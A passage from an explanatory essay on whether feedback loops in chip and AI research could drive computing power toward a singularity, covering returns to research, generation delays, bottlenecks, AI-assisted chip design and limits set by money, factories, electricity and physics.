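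The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research. It is the number of times price-performance doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. A singularity at constant spending requires a ratio greater than one.

The mathematical threshold is sharp but hard to see in practice. The table shows solutions to the equation for *c* with λ = 1 and three values of β. In each case, *c* initially grows at a rate that would double it every two years.

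| Year | β = 0.9 | β = 1 | β = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 46 | 32 | 25 |
| 20 | 5,600 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 50 | 10^20 | 34 million | 310,000 |
| 55 | infinite | 190 million | 780,000 |

After ten years, the singular case is less than twice the size of the slowest-growing case. Telling them apart would require very good data, and the returns to research might change over the following decades.

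Below the threshold, growing budgets can keep the process going. Suppose spending grows at a continuous rate *g*. In a steady state, computing power grows at the rate of spending plus the rate of price-performance. For price-performance to grow steadily too, *c*^λ*x*^(−β) has to stay constant, so price-performance grows λ/β times as fast as computing power. Combining the two gives

growth of computing power = *g*/(1 − λ/β)

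This has the same form as the demand loop's multiplier. If spending grows 10% a year and λ/β is 0.5, computing power grows 20% a year, half of it from spending and half from cheaper computation. If λ/β is 0.9, computing power grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year, which multiplies it by about 2.7 each year. Growth can be extremely fast without a singularity, but it stops being exponential if spending stops growing.

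Diminishing returns also help explain why Kurzweil's equation gives too much acceleration. With β above zero, exponentially growing research effort makes price-performance grow at a steady rate, because rising difficulty offsets the extra effort. Kurzweil's equation has no term for diminishing returns, so all the extra effort speeds up growth.

Randomness does not change the threshold for a singularity. Li and colleagues modeled improvements as arriving at random times, more often as capability rises, and found that a singularity is certain when λ/β is above 1 and impossible otherwise. The model gives a probability distribution over dates instead of a single date, and this distribution does not narrow relative to the time remaining as the singularity approaches.

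### Delays in the loop

All of these equations assume that an improvement helps with research as soon as it is made. But people have to design, manufacture and install a chip before it can help them design another. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

If the generation time is fixed at, say, two years, a singularity is impossible. Growth over the next two years then depends only on the computers that existed during the last two, and those were finite in number. The same reasoning applies to every later two-year period. In Li and colleagues' model with a fixed delay, growth is double-exponential when λ/β is above 1, meaning that the number of digits in the level of capability eventually multiplies by λ/β during each delay period.

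A singularity therefore requires generations to shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Generations of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years, but the total for generations of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit. Yudkowsky's version of the argument meets the condition for a singularity because it assumes that every part of the work, including manufacturing, speeds up along with the computers.

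Some kinds of delay still allow a singularity. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, studies equations in which growth depends on a fading memory of the whole past, and some of these reach infinity in finite time. This is compatible with the earlier result because a fading memory includes the very recent past, so part of the feedback is immediate. A singularity is prevented when all of the feedback is subject to a minimum delay, as it clearly is in making chips.

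Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. He thinks growth might instead speed up as AI takes over research, settle into a faster exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off. Growth can be fast without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, a decade of progress would take only a year.

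### What an infinity in a model means

Almost nobody who has written these equations expects a real quantity to become infinite. Solomonoff wrote that when equations in science give an infinity, they have usually stopped being valid near that point. Sandberg compares these infinities with the singularities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which mark the limits of the theories but are no reason to discard them. On this view, something the model leaves out must take over no later than the predicted date of the singularity.

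It also matters which quantity becomes infinite. Ord's example is the average time a system runs between failures, which is infinite for a system that never fails. Computation per dollar could likewise become infinite if someone gave computers away, even though no computer would be infinitely powerful. Total computing power could become infinite only if there were infinitely many computers or an infinitely powerful one.

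The world's population provides a completed test. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of it, going back to the time of Christ:

population = 179 billion/(2026.87 − year)^0.99

They explained it with a feedback loop. Animals that can't communicate compete with one another, so crowding slows their growth. People can cooperate, so a larger population might overcome hazards better and grow faster. If the percentage growth rate is roughly proportional to the population, then d*N*/d*t* is roughly proportional to *N*², and by Osgood's criterion the population becomes infinite at a finite date. The fit put that date at 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026.

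The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the estimate could be off by five and a half years either way. Von Foerster also didn't expect an infinite population, according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that he expected some form of regulation to limit the population.

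For decades the formula's estimates were only slightly too low, and a 1987 follow-up listed by Stuart Umpleby is titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, finds that the formula held until the 1990s. For the start of 2020, it gives 27 billion people, when the true figure was just under 8 billion. On 13 November 2026, the population was a little over 8 billion.

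By the end of 2025, the formula required the population to double every six months, less time than a pregnancy takes. A minimum generation time would have ruled out the singularity even with unlimited food and space. In practice the feedback failed much earlier, because people in richer and better-educated societies chose to have fewer children.

This was visible in the growth rate much earlier than in the total. In 1990 the formula's total was still within about 6% of the real population, but it implied growth of 2.7% a year and rising. Actual growth was below 2% and had been falling since the late 1960s.

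## Whether computers can speed up the improvement of computers

The research loop can drive computing power to infinity only if research effort keeps growing along with it. The number of human engineers can't grow that fast, so computers would have to take over designing and making better computers. Economists have a fairly good estimate of how quickly chip research gets harder, but they agree much less on how much of that research computers could do.

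### How much research each doubling takes

For more than forty years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but each doubling took more research than the one before. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that keeping up this pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Nobody has a full count of the people involved, so the paper divides what chip makers and their suppliers spent on research by the wages of highly skilled workers.

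Between 1971 and 2014, density grew at a continuous rate of 35% a year while research effort grew 6.8% a year. Bloom and colleagues modeled diminishing returns using the equation with λ and β from the previous section, setting λ to 1. Their β for chips is about 0.2, the ratio of those two growth rates, so each doubling of density took about 14% more research than the last. For productivity in the US economy as a whole, they put β at 3.1, so each doubling took almost nine times as much research as the last. Although Moore's law is their best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, chip research got harder very slowly relative to its progress.

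An 18-fold increase in effort is a little over four doublings, and density doubled about 21 times in the same period. Returns to research were therefore about five, if density is used as a proxy for price-performance. If λ were less than 1, so that doubling the number of researchers less than doubled the rate of progress, β would also be smaller and the ratio would still be about five.

### Slower progress with people, faster progress with computers

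If the number of researchers had stopped growing, the doubling time would have risen from two years to 3.4 years after a decade and 4.7 years after two decades, assuming a β of 0.19. The industry avoided this by hiring more people, but it can't keep doing that forever.

The same estimate would instead imply faster and faster doublings if computers did all the research and spending on them stayed constant. Each doubling of price-performance would then double the research effort, while the next doubling would need only 14% more research, so it would take 43% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took two years, infinitely many would fit into 4.7 years. Returns of five are far above the threshold of one from the previous section.

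Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short reply to an early version of the paper, objects to treating exponential growth as the natural baseline. It argues that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so it was hardly surprising that the next doubling took 25 times as many researchers (the figure at the time). Those numbers also give returns of about five.

The returns may have fallen since. If research effort kept growing 6.8% a year after 2015, the 21% annual growth in GPU price-performance that Coyle and Hampton found implies returns of about 2.8. Their average for CPUs, 3% a year, implies returns of only 0.4, well below the threshold. Leaving out the benchmark that got worse raises this to about 1.3. These figures are rough because research takes years to reach a product and effort may not have kept growing at its old pace.

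Each of these estimates also attributes all the progress to the measured research, although some progress came from universities, other industries and experience in factories. If those sources didn't grow with computing power, automating the research that companies pay for would have less effect than the ratio suggests.

### Nordhaus's tests

If computers were replacing human labor on a large scale, economic statistics should start to show it. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed several tests based on this idea and applied them to the United States. The paper later appeared in a journal as Nordhaus (2021), but the results here come from the 2017 version.

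His model has two inputs, labor and "information capital", which improves rapidly. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can use one input in place of the other. If it is below one, labor becomes the bottleneck and better computers eventually stop mattering. If it is above one, production shifts toward information capital, which the economy itself produces, so growth speeds up.

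In his simulation, the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year and the elasticity is 1.25. Economic growth looks ordinary for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are growing 200% a year, even though labor receives almost none of the total income.

Nordhaus calls this a Singularity and dates it to the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. It isn't a finite-time singularity. Once capital does nearly everything, the capital stock *K* in his model follows

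d*K*/d*t* = *sc*e^(*ht*) × *K*

where *s* is the savings rate, *c* is a constant and *h* is the rate at which capital improves. This has the same form as Kurzweil's second equation, so growth is double-exponential.

| What the test measures | Sign of an approaching Singularity | What Nordhaus found | Extrapolated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labor | Elasticity above 1 | Close to 1, too uncertain to tell | – |
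| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s and has been slow since 1970 | – |
| Capital's share of income | Rising | Up about 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital per unit of output | Rising ever faster | Fell slowly from 1960 | – |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising toward 100% | Rising, although the share of computers themselves fell recently | More than a century away |
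| Unmeasured gains from computers | Faster productivity growth in industries that use them | No broad increase up to 2014 | – |

Two of the six tests are weakly positive, three are negative and one is ambiguous. Nordhaus also looked at demand, using US spending on 89 kinds of goods and services from 1929 to 2012. Faster growth would require people to spend a rising share of their money on whatever gets cheaper fastest, but that share fell slightly.

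The test based on capital's share is still positive on 2026 data, but the date it implies for a takeoff in growth is still distant. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US national income, and the year was on track to be the first below half since records began in 1929, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The remaining 50.4% covers more than Nordhaus's capital share, which was around 40% in 2015. At the pace he measured, even this broader share would not reach 80%, the level at which growth takes off in his simulation, until about 2089.

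But a straight line is a poor way to extrapolate capital's share. In the model, the ratio of capital's income to labor's rises as a power of effective capital per worker. With an elasticity of 1.25, the power is 0.2, and capital's share goes from 40% to 80% only after effective capital per worker has grown nearly 7,800-fold. With an elasticity of 2, the power is 0.5, and 36-fold growth is enough. The date when capital's share reaches 80% therefore depends mostly on the elasticity, which Nordhaus found too uncertain to tell whether it is above or below one.

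The tests also measure effects on the whole economy. Computers could transform chip research long before productivity statistics changed, because chip research employs a tiny share of the workforce. The negative results are therefore good evidence that no economy-wide acceleration had begun, but only weak evidence against a feedback loop inside the chip industry.

### Three loops with different delays

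Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and economic growth, has developed several models of what would happen if AI systems could do research. His 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, starts from the standard idea that more output once supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further, until birth rates fell. If AI systems could replace workers, more output could again lead to more researchers, because it could be used to build computers that run them.

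In his 2023 model, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, automation is gradual. As developers spend more on training and algorithms improve, AI takes over more tasks, including some of the research on software and chips. Tasks that still need people limit the gains from automating the others. His central estimate is that it takes about three years to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them.

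*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separates the feedback into three loops. AI could improve AI software, chip technology or chip production.

| What AI improves | Who does the work now | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | AI companies | Experiments and training runs, lasting from hours to months |
| Chip technology | Chip designers, chip makers and equipment makers | A year or more to design a chip, then months in the factory |
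| Chip production | Builders and operators of factories | Years to build a factory and equip it |

The software loop is the fastest because a better algorithm can run on existing chips the day it is ready. Improvements in chip technology can use existing factories if only the design changes, but a new manufacturing process usually needs new machines. The production loop is the slowest, and it also needs physical labor, so fully automating it would take robots as well as AI.

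Software research has a shorter delay than chip research, but its measured returns seem to be lower. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden use a central estimate of about 1.2 for software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, compared with about five for chips. Software is therefore close to the threshold, while chip research seems to be well above it. They estimate a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. Both estimates assume a fixed supply of computing hardware.

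The loops can also reinforce one another, because total research effort depends on the product of how much computing power is available and how efficiently the algorithms use it. If each doubling of that effort brings 0.6 doublings in software and 0.6 in price-performance, it leads to another 1.2 doublings of total effort, although neither loop would pass the threshold alone. Better algorithms could therefore speed up the growth of the world's computing power.

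All these forecasts depend on AI that can replace researchers, and existing systems mostly help them. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, which summarizes research on the three loops, assumes that capabilities will keep advancing and describes what would follow. It doesn't estimate whether or when AI could do the work of a human employee.

### Work that computers can't speed up

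The slowest step in a series of tasks limits how fast the whole series can go. Suppose developing a new chip takes two years, with 60% of that time spent on design and analysis and 40% on making and testing prototypes. If AI made the design and analysis instantaneous, the whole process would be only 2.5 times as fast.

Nordhaus uses airplane pilots to show how much automating the last part of a job can matter. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none raises it without limit. Similarly, research that is 99% automated can be much slower than fully automated research, because human work still limits its speed.

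Several researchers at Epoch AI have made similar arguments against forecasts of a sudden acceleration. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Erdil and Barnett argue that a researcher's job involves much more than abstract reasoning, including coordinating with colleagues, handling equipment and keeping track of long projects. An AI system that could do all of this could also do many other jobs, so they expect AI to spread through the wider economy before research is fully automated. Erdil has also argued that the need for experiments limits AI research. Past progress came from increasing both the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments, so it isn't evidence that more researchers alone would have been enough.

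The elasticity of substitution can make this precise. Suppose thinking and physical experiments contribute equally to research at the start, then AI makes thinking unlimited while the number of experiments stays the same. The most that research can speed up is:

- twofold with an elasticity of 0.5
- 16-fold with an elasticity of 0.8
- 512-fold with an elasticity of 0.9
- without limit with an elasticity of 1 or more

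A small error in the elasticity therefore makes an enormous difference, and nobody has measured it well. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their data can support either side of the argument, depending on the model. In their basic model, computing power and researchers were good substitutes. When they accounted for the need for ever larger models in frontier experiments, the two became complements, so a shortage of either would hold back progress.

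Davidson has replied that economists' elasticities come mostly from ordinary industries, where nobody has tried replacing a workforce with another thousands of times its size. Better researchers might also learn more from each experiment, or find small, cheap experiments that teach them as much as large ones. This argument is more convincing for software than for chips. Simulations can replace some tests of a circuit, but a new manufacturing process has to work on real wafers, and a defect that appears in one chip in a thousand may be impossible to find without making thousands of chips.

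The industry's history also suggests that computers have been poor substitutes for chip engineers. Between 1971 and 2014, computing power per dollar rose more than 100-million-fold, and engineers made full use of it. Programs lay out circuits, check them for errors and simulate how they will behave, and nobody could draw a modern chip by hand. Yet keeping up the same pace of improvement took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. If calculation could have replaced engineers' judgment, each researcher should have become far more productive. This is strong evidence about the design software of those decades, but weaker evidence about AI systems that can write code and reason about a design.

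The next table combines the returns for chips with delays and bottlenecks. A new generation of computers arrives every two years, the first generation doubles price-performance, and β is 0.19. Spending is constant, and research in each period uses only the computers available at its start. In the fourth column, thinking and experiments each have a weight of one half, with an elasticity of 1, and the amount of experimental work does not grow. The fifth column instead caps research at three times its starting rate.

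| Year | Constant number of people | Computers do all research | Experiments don't grow | Research at most triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 81 | 14 | 25 |
| 8 | 10 | 800,000 | 56 | 72 |

With full automation and no bottleneck, the two-year delay prevents a singularity, but growth is still absurdly fast, including a 10,000-fold improvement within a single generation. The bottlenecks slow growth much more. In the last two columns, price-performance rises 56- and 72-fold in eight years, compared with 24-fold at the recent rate of 49% a year. That would be a large speed-up, but chips have improved faster in some past decades. If the equation held indefinitely, growth would still accelerate in the fourth column, because half of five is more than one, but would eventually slow in the fifth.

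### AI in chip design and manufacturing

Computers already improve computers measurably, though most published gains cover a single step. Google has used an AI system called AlphaChip to arrange blocks of circuitry on its own AI chips. Shorter wires between blocks waste less power and carry signals sooner. According to Google's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024), the system placed 25 blocks on the TPU v6e, with wires 6.2% shorter than in layouts by human experts. Outside researchers have disputed how well the method compares with good conventional software, so the gain over existing tools is uncertain.

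Nvidia used to need about ten people for most of a year to move a library of standard circuit cells to a new manufacturing process. In 2022 its chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that an AI program running on a few graphics processors could do most of the job in a few days. It produced usable layouts for 92% of the cells, and 12% were smaller than the human designs. The program saved a lot of labor on this one task, and the smaller cells also made the chips slightly better.

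Google's *AlphaEvolve: A coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery* (2025) reports gains in several parts of the loop. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests them automatically and builds on the best. It found:

- a way to schedule jobs that recovered 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centers
- a faster version of one calculation used to train Gemini, which cut the training time by 1%
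- unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, which Google removed from the design of a future AI chip

The last result belongs to the chip technology loop, and the second comes closest to AI improving itself, because a Gemini model helped speed up the training of Gemini models. But the gains are small. At the recent rate of 49% a year, chip price-performance improves by 0.7% in about six days. AlphaEvolve or its successors would have to keep finding such savings at a growing rate to produce a lasting acceleration.

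One step in chip manufacturing shows a much larger gain. Before a factory can print a pattern on a wafer, computers have to calculate how light will distort it and adjust the mask to compensate. Nvidia said in 2024 that 350 systems with H100 chips could replace 40,000 systems with ordinary processors for this work, and TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, began using Nvidia's software in production. The newest chips therefore help make the next ones, but wafers still spend months in the factory, and calculating the masks faster doesn't shorten that time.

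None of these examples measures the whole loop. Measuring it would require comparing how fast chips improve with and without AI tools, given the same engineers, factories and budgets. Every leading company uses such tools, so there is no obvious comparison group.

### Google DeepMind's two statements

The broadest evidence so far comes from AI research, where feedback should appear first because the delays are short. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. Some of the work was being automated, but people were still involved.

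Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the production code at Google's laboratory, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The laboratory's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, but Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and more investment.

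The following month, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he made the remark to the *Financial Times* after the company released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. He did not claim that the process runs without people.

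The two statements can both be true. If AI halves the time needed for a quarter of the work and nothing else changes, the whole project takes one-eighth less time. A manager could reasonably call that a major factor, but it would be hard to see in an index of capabilities that also depends on computing power and staff. More frequent releases also don't necessarily mean faster progress, since the four models made different trade-offs between speed and depth.

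The interview also came several weeks after the report, and the feedback may have strengthened in that time. The report is based on a measured trend, while the interview gives one executive's judgment and no figure for the size of the effect. On this evidence, AI was doing a large share of the coding at Google DeepMind by late 2026 without clearly changing the pace of the laboratory's progress. Both statements are about AI models, and the same help with chips would take at least another year to reach customers, or longer if it required a new factory.

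## Limits set by money, factories, power and physics

Computing power can keep growing only while buyers can pay for more chips, factories can make them and power stations can supply their electricity. The table gives the approximate year in which growth would reach each limit if it continued at its current pace.

| Limit | What grows, and how fast | Year |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips need every advanced lithography machine | AI data center capacity, 2.2-fold a year | 2028 |
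| Chip sales equal a tenth of world output | Chip sales, 1.44-fold a year | 2032 |
| AI uses as much electricity as the whole world does today | AI data center capacity, 2.2-fold a year | 2032 |
| Today's transistor technology reaches its best efficiency | Computation per unit of energy, 1.43-fold a year | about 2038 |
| Chip sales equal all of world output | Chip sales, 1.44-fold a year | 2039 |
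| Chips reach the minimum energy for erasing a bit | Computation per unit of energy, 1.43-fold a year | 2060s or 2070s |
| Computers use up the capacity of the observable universe | Computing power, 2.5-fold a year | about 2250 |

These dates are not forecasts, because growth would slow before it reached any of the limits.

### How long spending can outgrow the economy

World output was $118 trillion in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World*. If chip sales kept growing 44% a year from the $2.60 trillion that WSTS forecasts for 2027, they would match 2025's world output in ten and a half years. At 15% a year, close to the industry's average from 1968 to 2002, they would take 27 years.

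World output is growing too. Without adjustment for inflation, it rose 4.6% a year between 2021 and 2025. If that continues, chips will take 2% of it in 2027, up from 0.6% in 2024, and larger shares in these years:

| Share of world output | Sales grow 44% a year | Sales grow 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2030 | 2037 |
| 10% | 2032 | 2044 |
| 100% | 2039 | 2068 |

The world spends about 10% of its output on health care, so spending even that share on chips would be extraordinary. Much of the recent rise in chip spending reflects higher memory prices rather than more computing power.

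Spending on AI alone is rising even faster. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment will total about $1 trillion in 2026, or 0.9% of world output. AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* forecasts that AI capital spending will grow 76% in 2026, down from a peak of 85% in 2024, and that its growth rate will keep falling through 2030. At 76% a year, AI investment would reach a tenth of world output in less than five years. AllianceBernstein also cites a technology executive who thinks spending could reach $4 trillion in 2030, or about 2.7% of world output. That would require growth of only 41% a year.

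Once the share of income spent on chips stops rising, spending grows only as fast as the economy. The computing power sold then grows with price-performance and world output. Epoch AI puts the growth of AI chips' price-performance at 49% a year, and Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reports a forecast of 3.1% for the world economy. Together they give

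1.49 × 1.03 = 1.53-fold a year

or a doubling every 19 months, compared with every nine months recently. After ten years, annual sales of computing power would be about 70 times as high, instead of 9,500 times.

Even growth of 1.53-fold a year may not last. Price-performance improves because companies pay for research, and research budgets would also stop outgrowing the economy. If research effort grew 3% a year and returns were about five, as Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for chips up to 2014, price-performance growth would eventually slow to about 16% a year. Computing power would then grow about 1.2-fold a year.

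But if spending on computing is limited to a share of world income, the limit rises as income grows. If AI made the world economy grow 30% a year, computing power could grow 1.94-fold a year without taking a larger share of income. This is the main way the feedback loops could raise the limit.

### The argument for a slowdown around 2030

Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) applies this reasoning to the computers that train the largest AI models. The system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 had about 24,000 chips. The site planned for 2026 in Abilene, Texas, would have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones. Total computing power would grow about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Better price-performance accounts for about 1.4-fold of that annual growth. The rest comes from spending, which has to rise 2.35-fold a year.

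The Abilene site would cost about $25 billion. On the same trend, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 system borderline plausible and the 2030 system unlikely unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If spending on the largest system stops rising, growth in its computing power falls to 1.4-fold a year. The 2028 system would have about 2,000 times the computing power of the 2022 system, and at that rate the next 2,000-fold gain would take until about 2050.

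The world economy could afford a $770 billion system, which would cost about 0.5% of world output in 2030 and less than Goldman Sachs expects the world to invest in AI in 2026. The difficulty is that one developer, or a few working together, would have to expect enough revenue to justify it.

One reply under the essay starts from the supply of chips instead of money. It multiplies chip area by performance per unit of area, as Dean's forecast does, and estimates growth of about 1.56-fold a year after the slowdown. Part of the difference from the essay's estimate comes from profit margins, which should shrink if demand stops growing so quickly. Nesov answered that removing the margins could cut the cost of a system by 60% at most, a one-time gain worth less than three years of progress at 1.4-fold a year. The two sides then agreed that about 1.55-fold a year was plausible if investment also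 kept growing slowly. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold gain would come around 2045.

Other forecasts identify no technical barrier before 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that exponential growth in computing power, algorithms and data is feasible until around 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* goes further and predicts that the trends will continue, although it lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy as credible reasons for an earlier slowdown. Neither contradicts Nesov's forecast, in which the slowdown comes mostly at the end of the decade and depends on whether anyone is willing to pay.

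OpenAI's plans in 2025 had a similar shape. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) converted the company's spending forecasts into computing power and found that it would grow at close to the historical rate until about 2028, then more slowly. But such plans go out of date quickly. AllianceBernstein reports that AI companies raised their spending plans by 131% between May 2025 and May 2026.

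Money was not yet the tightest constraint in 2026. A case study of Anthropic in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But it found that capital spending at five large technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw down savings, so growth would depend more on what lenders and investors believe.

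### Factories and the machines inside them

Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, is the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. TSMC's Fab 18, which started production in 2020, cost about $17 billion. If factory costs keep doubling every four years and the world economy doubles every 25, a single factory will cost as much as the world produces in a year around 2080. Another estimate, in which costs rise 13% a year, puts that date after 2100.

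A more expensive factory usually makes more or better chips, so Rock's law does not by itself raise the cost of a chip. It does reduce the number of companies that can afford to compete. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still make the most advanced processors. Building a smaller factory doesn't help much because some of the equipment doesn't scale down. For example, the most advanced lithography machines make extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin to turn them into plasma. A much weaker laser would produce no usable light.

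ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, discussed how their supply limits AI. According to Kandek (2026), who published notes on the interview, one gigawatt of data center capacity filled with Nvidia's Rubin chips needs:

- about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometer process and 6,000 from its 5-nanometer process
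- about 170,000 wafers of DRAM
- about two million exposures on EUV machines, or a year's work for 3.5 of them

About 300 of the machines were in use in early 2026. If all of them were used for AI chips, they could supply roughly 86 gigawatts' worth a year.

If AI's needs kept growing 2.2-fold a year, they would overtake the supply of EUV machines in about a year and a half. That growth rate comes from Europe 2031, which measures AI computing by the power it needs and puts world capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Capacity would therefore grow by 36 gigawatts in 2026, and making the chips for it would occupy about 126 machines. ASML can make around 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026, plans 30% more for 2027 and is studying another 30% increase for 2028 (ASML, 2026). The total in use would then grow 23% a year, reaching about 560 by the end of 2028.

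This calculation is rough, because chips older than Rubin need fewer EUV exposures and each machine can become more productive. But it is consistent with what the industry expects. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts that customers expect their supply to fall short of demand until at least 2028. Patel expected ASML to make a little over 100 machines a year by 2030, but the company may now reach 110 in 2028, which would raise the limit sooner.

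Once all the machines are making AI chips, the output of AI computing power can grow only through more machines and better chips. If the number of machines grows 23% a year and performance per unit of chip area grows 1.35-fold, as Dean estimates, that output would grow about 1.7-fold a year. The limit on money allows similar growth, 1.53-fold a year.

Memory and packaging could limit output even earlier. A gigawatt of Rubin chips needs almost three times as many memory wafers as processor wafers. Gartner expects memory to stay scarce in 2027 despite new capacity, according to IANS's *Global semiconductor revenue likely to touch $1.9 trillion in 2027* (2026). Packaging, which mounts the processor and its memory stacks on a shared base, requires separate production lines. Europe 2031 cites memory and packaging as reasons actual output will be well below what the EUV machines allow. It assumes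 that half of the machines' capacity goes to AI, and forecasts that total AI capacity will reach about 370 gigawatts by 2031.

### Time to build

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger investments take longer to pay off, which slows growth even if the money is available. It gives these approximate delays:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Delay |
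|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center and power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major factory upgrade | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On average, a tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the delay. Most investors would not commit a thousand times as much money at once, so they invest in stages and wait to see what each stage earns. Longer delays put more time between stages. Epoch AI estimated that a developer starting with $15 billion of computing power and expanding it 2.2-fold a year would reach $1 trillion around 2030 if delays did not lengthen, but around 2035 if they did.

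The argument depends on investors waiting for results. They might rely on test scores or early revenue instead, and they can start slow steps, such as permits, before committing the rest of the money. Builders can also work much faster than usual, as when xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days. A site of that size normally takes one to two years. Epoch AI still expects a slowdown but says it could be considerably smaller than its estimate.

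### Electricity

AI data centers use tens of gigawatts of power, comparable to what the state of New York uses. Epoch AI finds that since mid-2024, record power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold a year), while record computing power has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold a year). Computing power per watt at the largest sites has therefore grown about 1.43-fold a year.

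The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, nearly 120 times AI's power capacity at the start of 2026. If that capacity grew 2.2-fold a year, AI would need all of the world's current output after six years. Growth may already be slower. If the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year and each watt supports 1.43 times as much computing power each year, the power the new chips need grows 1.75-fold a year. At that rate, AI would need all of the current output after about eight and a half years. Electricity supply can also grow, but much more slowly than AI has. Sunlight delivers about 50,000 times as much power to the Earth as the world's power stations generate, so the physical supply is far from exhausted.

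A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so most of the sites that will open by early 2028 are already under construction. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s in November 2026. The largest planned for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, would have 3.7 million. At that rate, the computing power of the largest site doubles in about eleven months instead of seven. Epoch AI's database covers less than half of the world's AI computing power, so it may be missing a larger project. But Nesov's trend would require a training system equal to about 15 million H100s in 2028, and that system would have to combine several sites of Hyperion's size.

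### What physics allows

The first physical limit is on the energy efficiency of CMOS, the design used in nearly all chips today, which pairs two types of transistor so that little current flows except when they switch. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the least energy CMOS could use by adding up the energy needed to switch transistors, the energy lost in the wires between them and the energy lost to current leaking through transistors that are off. Its central estimate is that CMOS chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the chips of 2023, which would take about 15 years if efficiency improved 1.43-fold a year.

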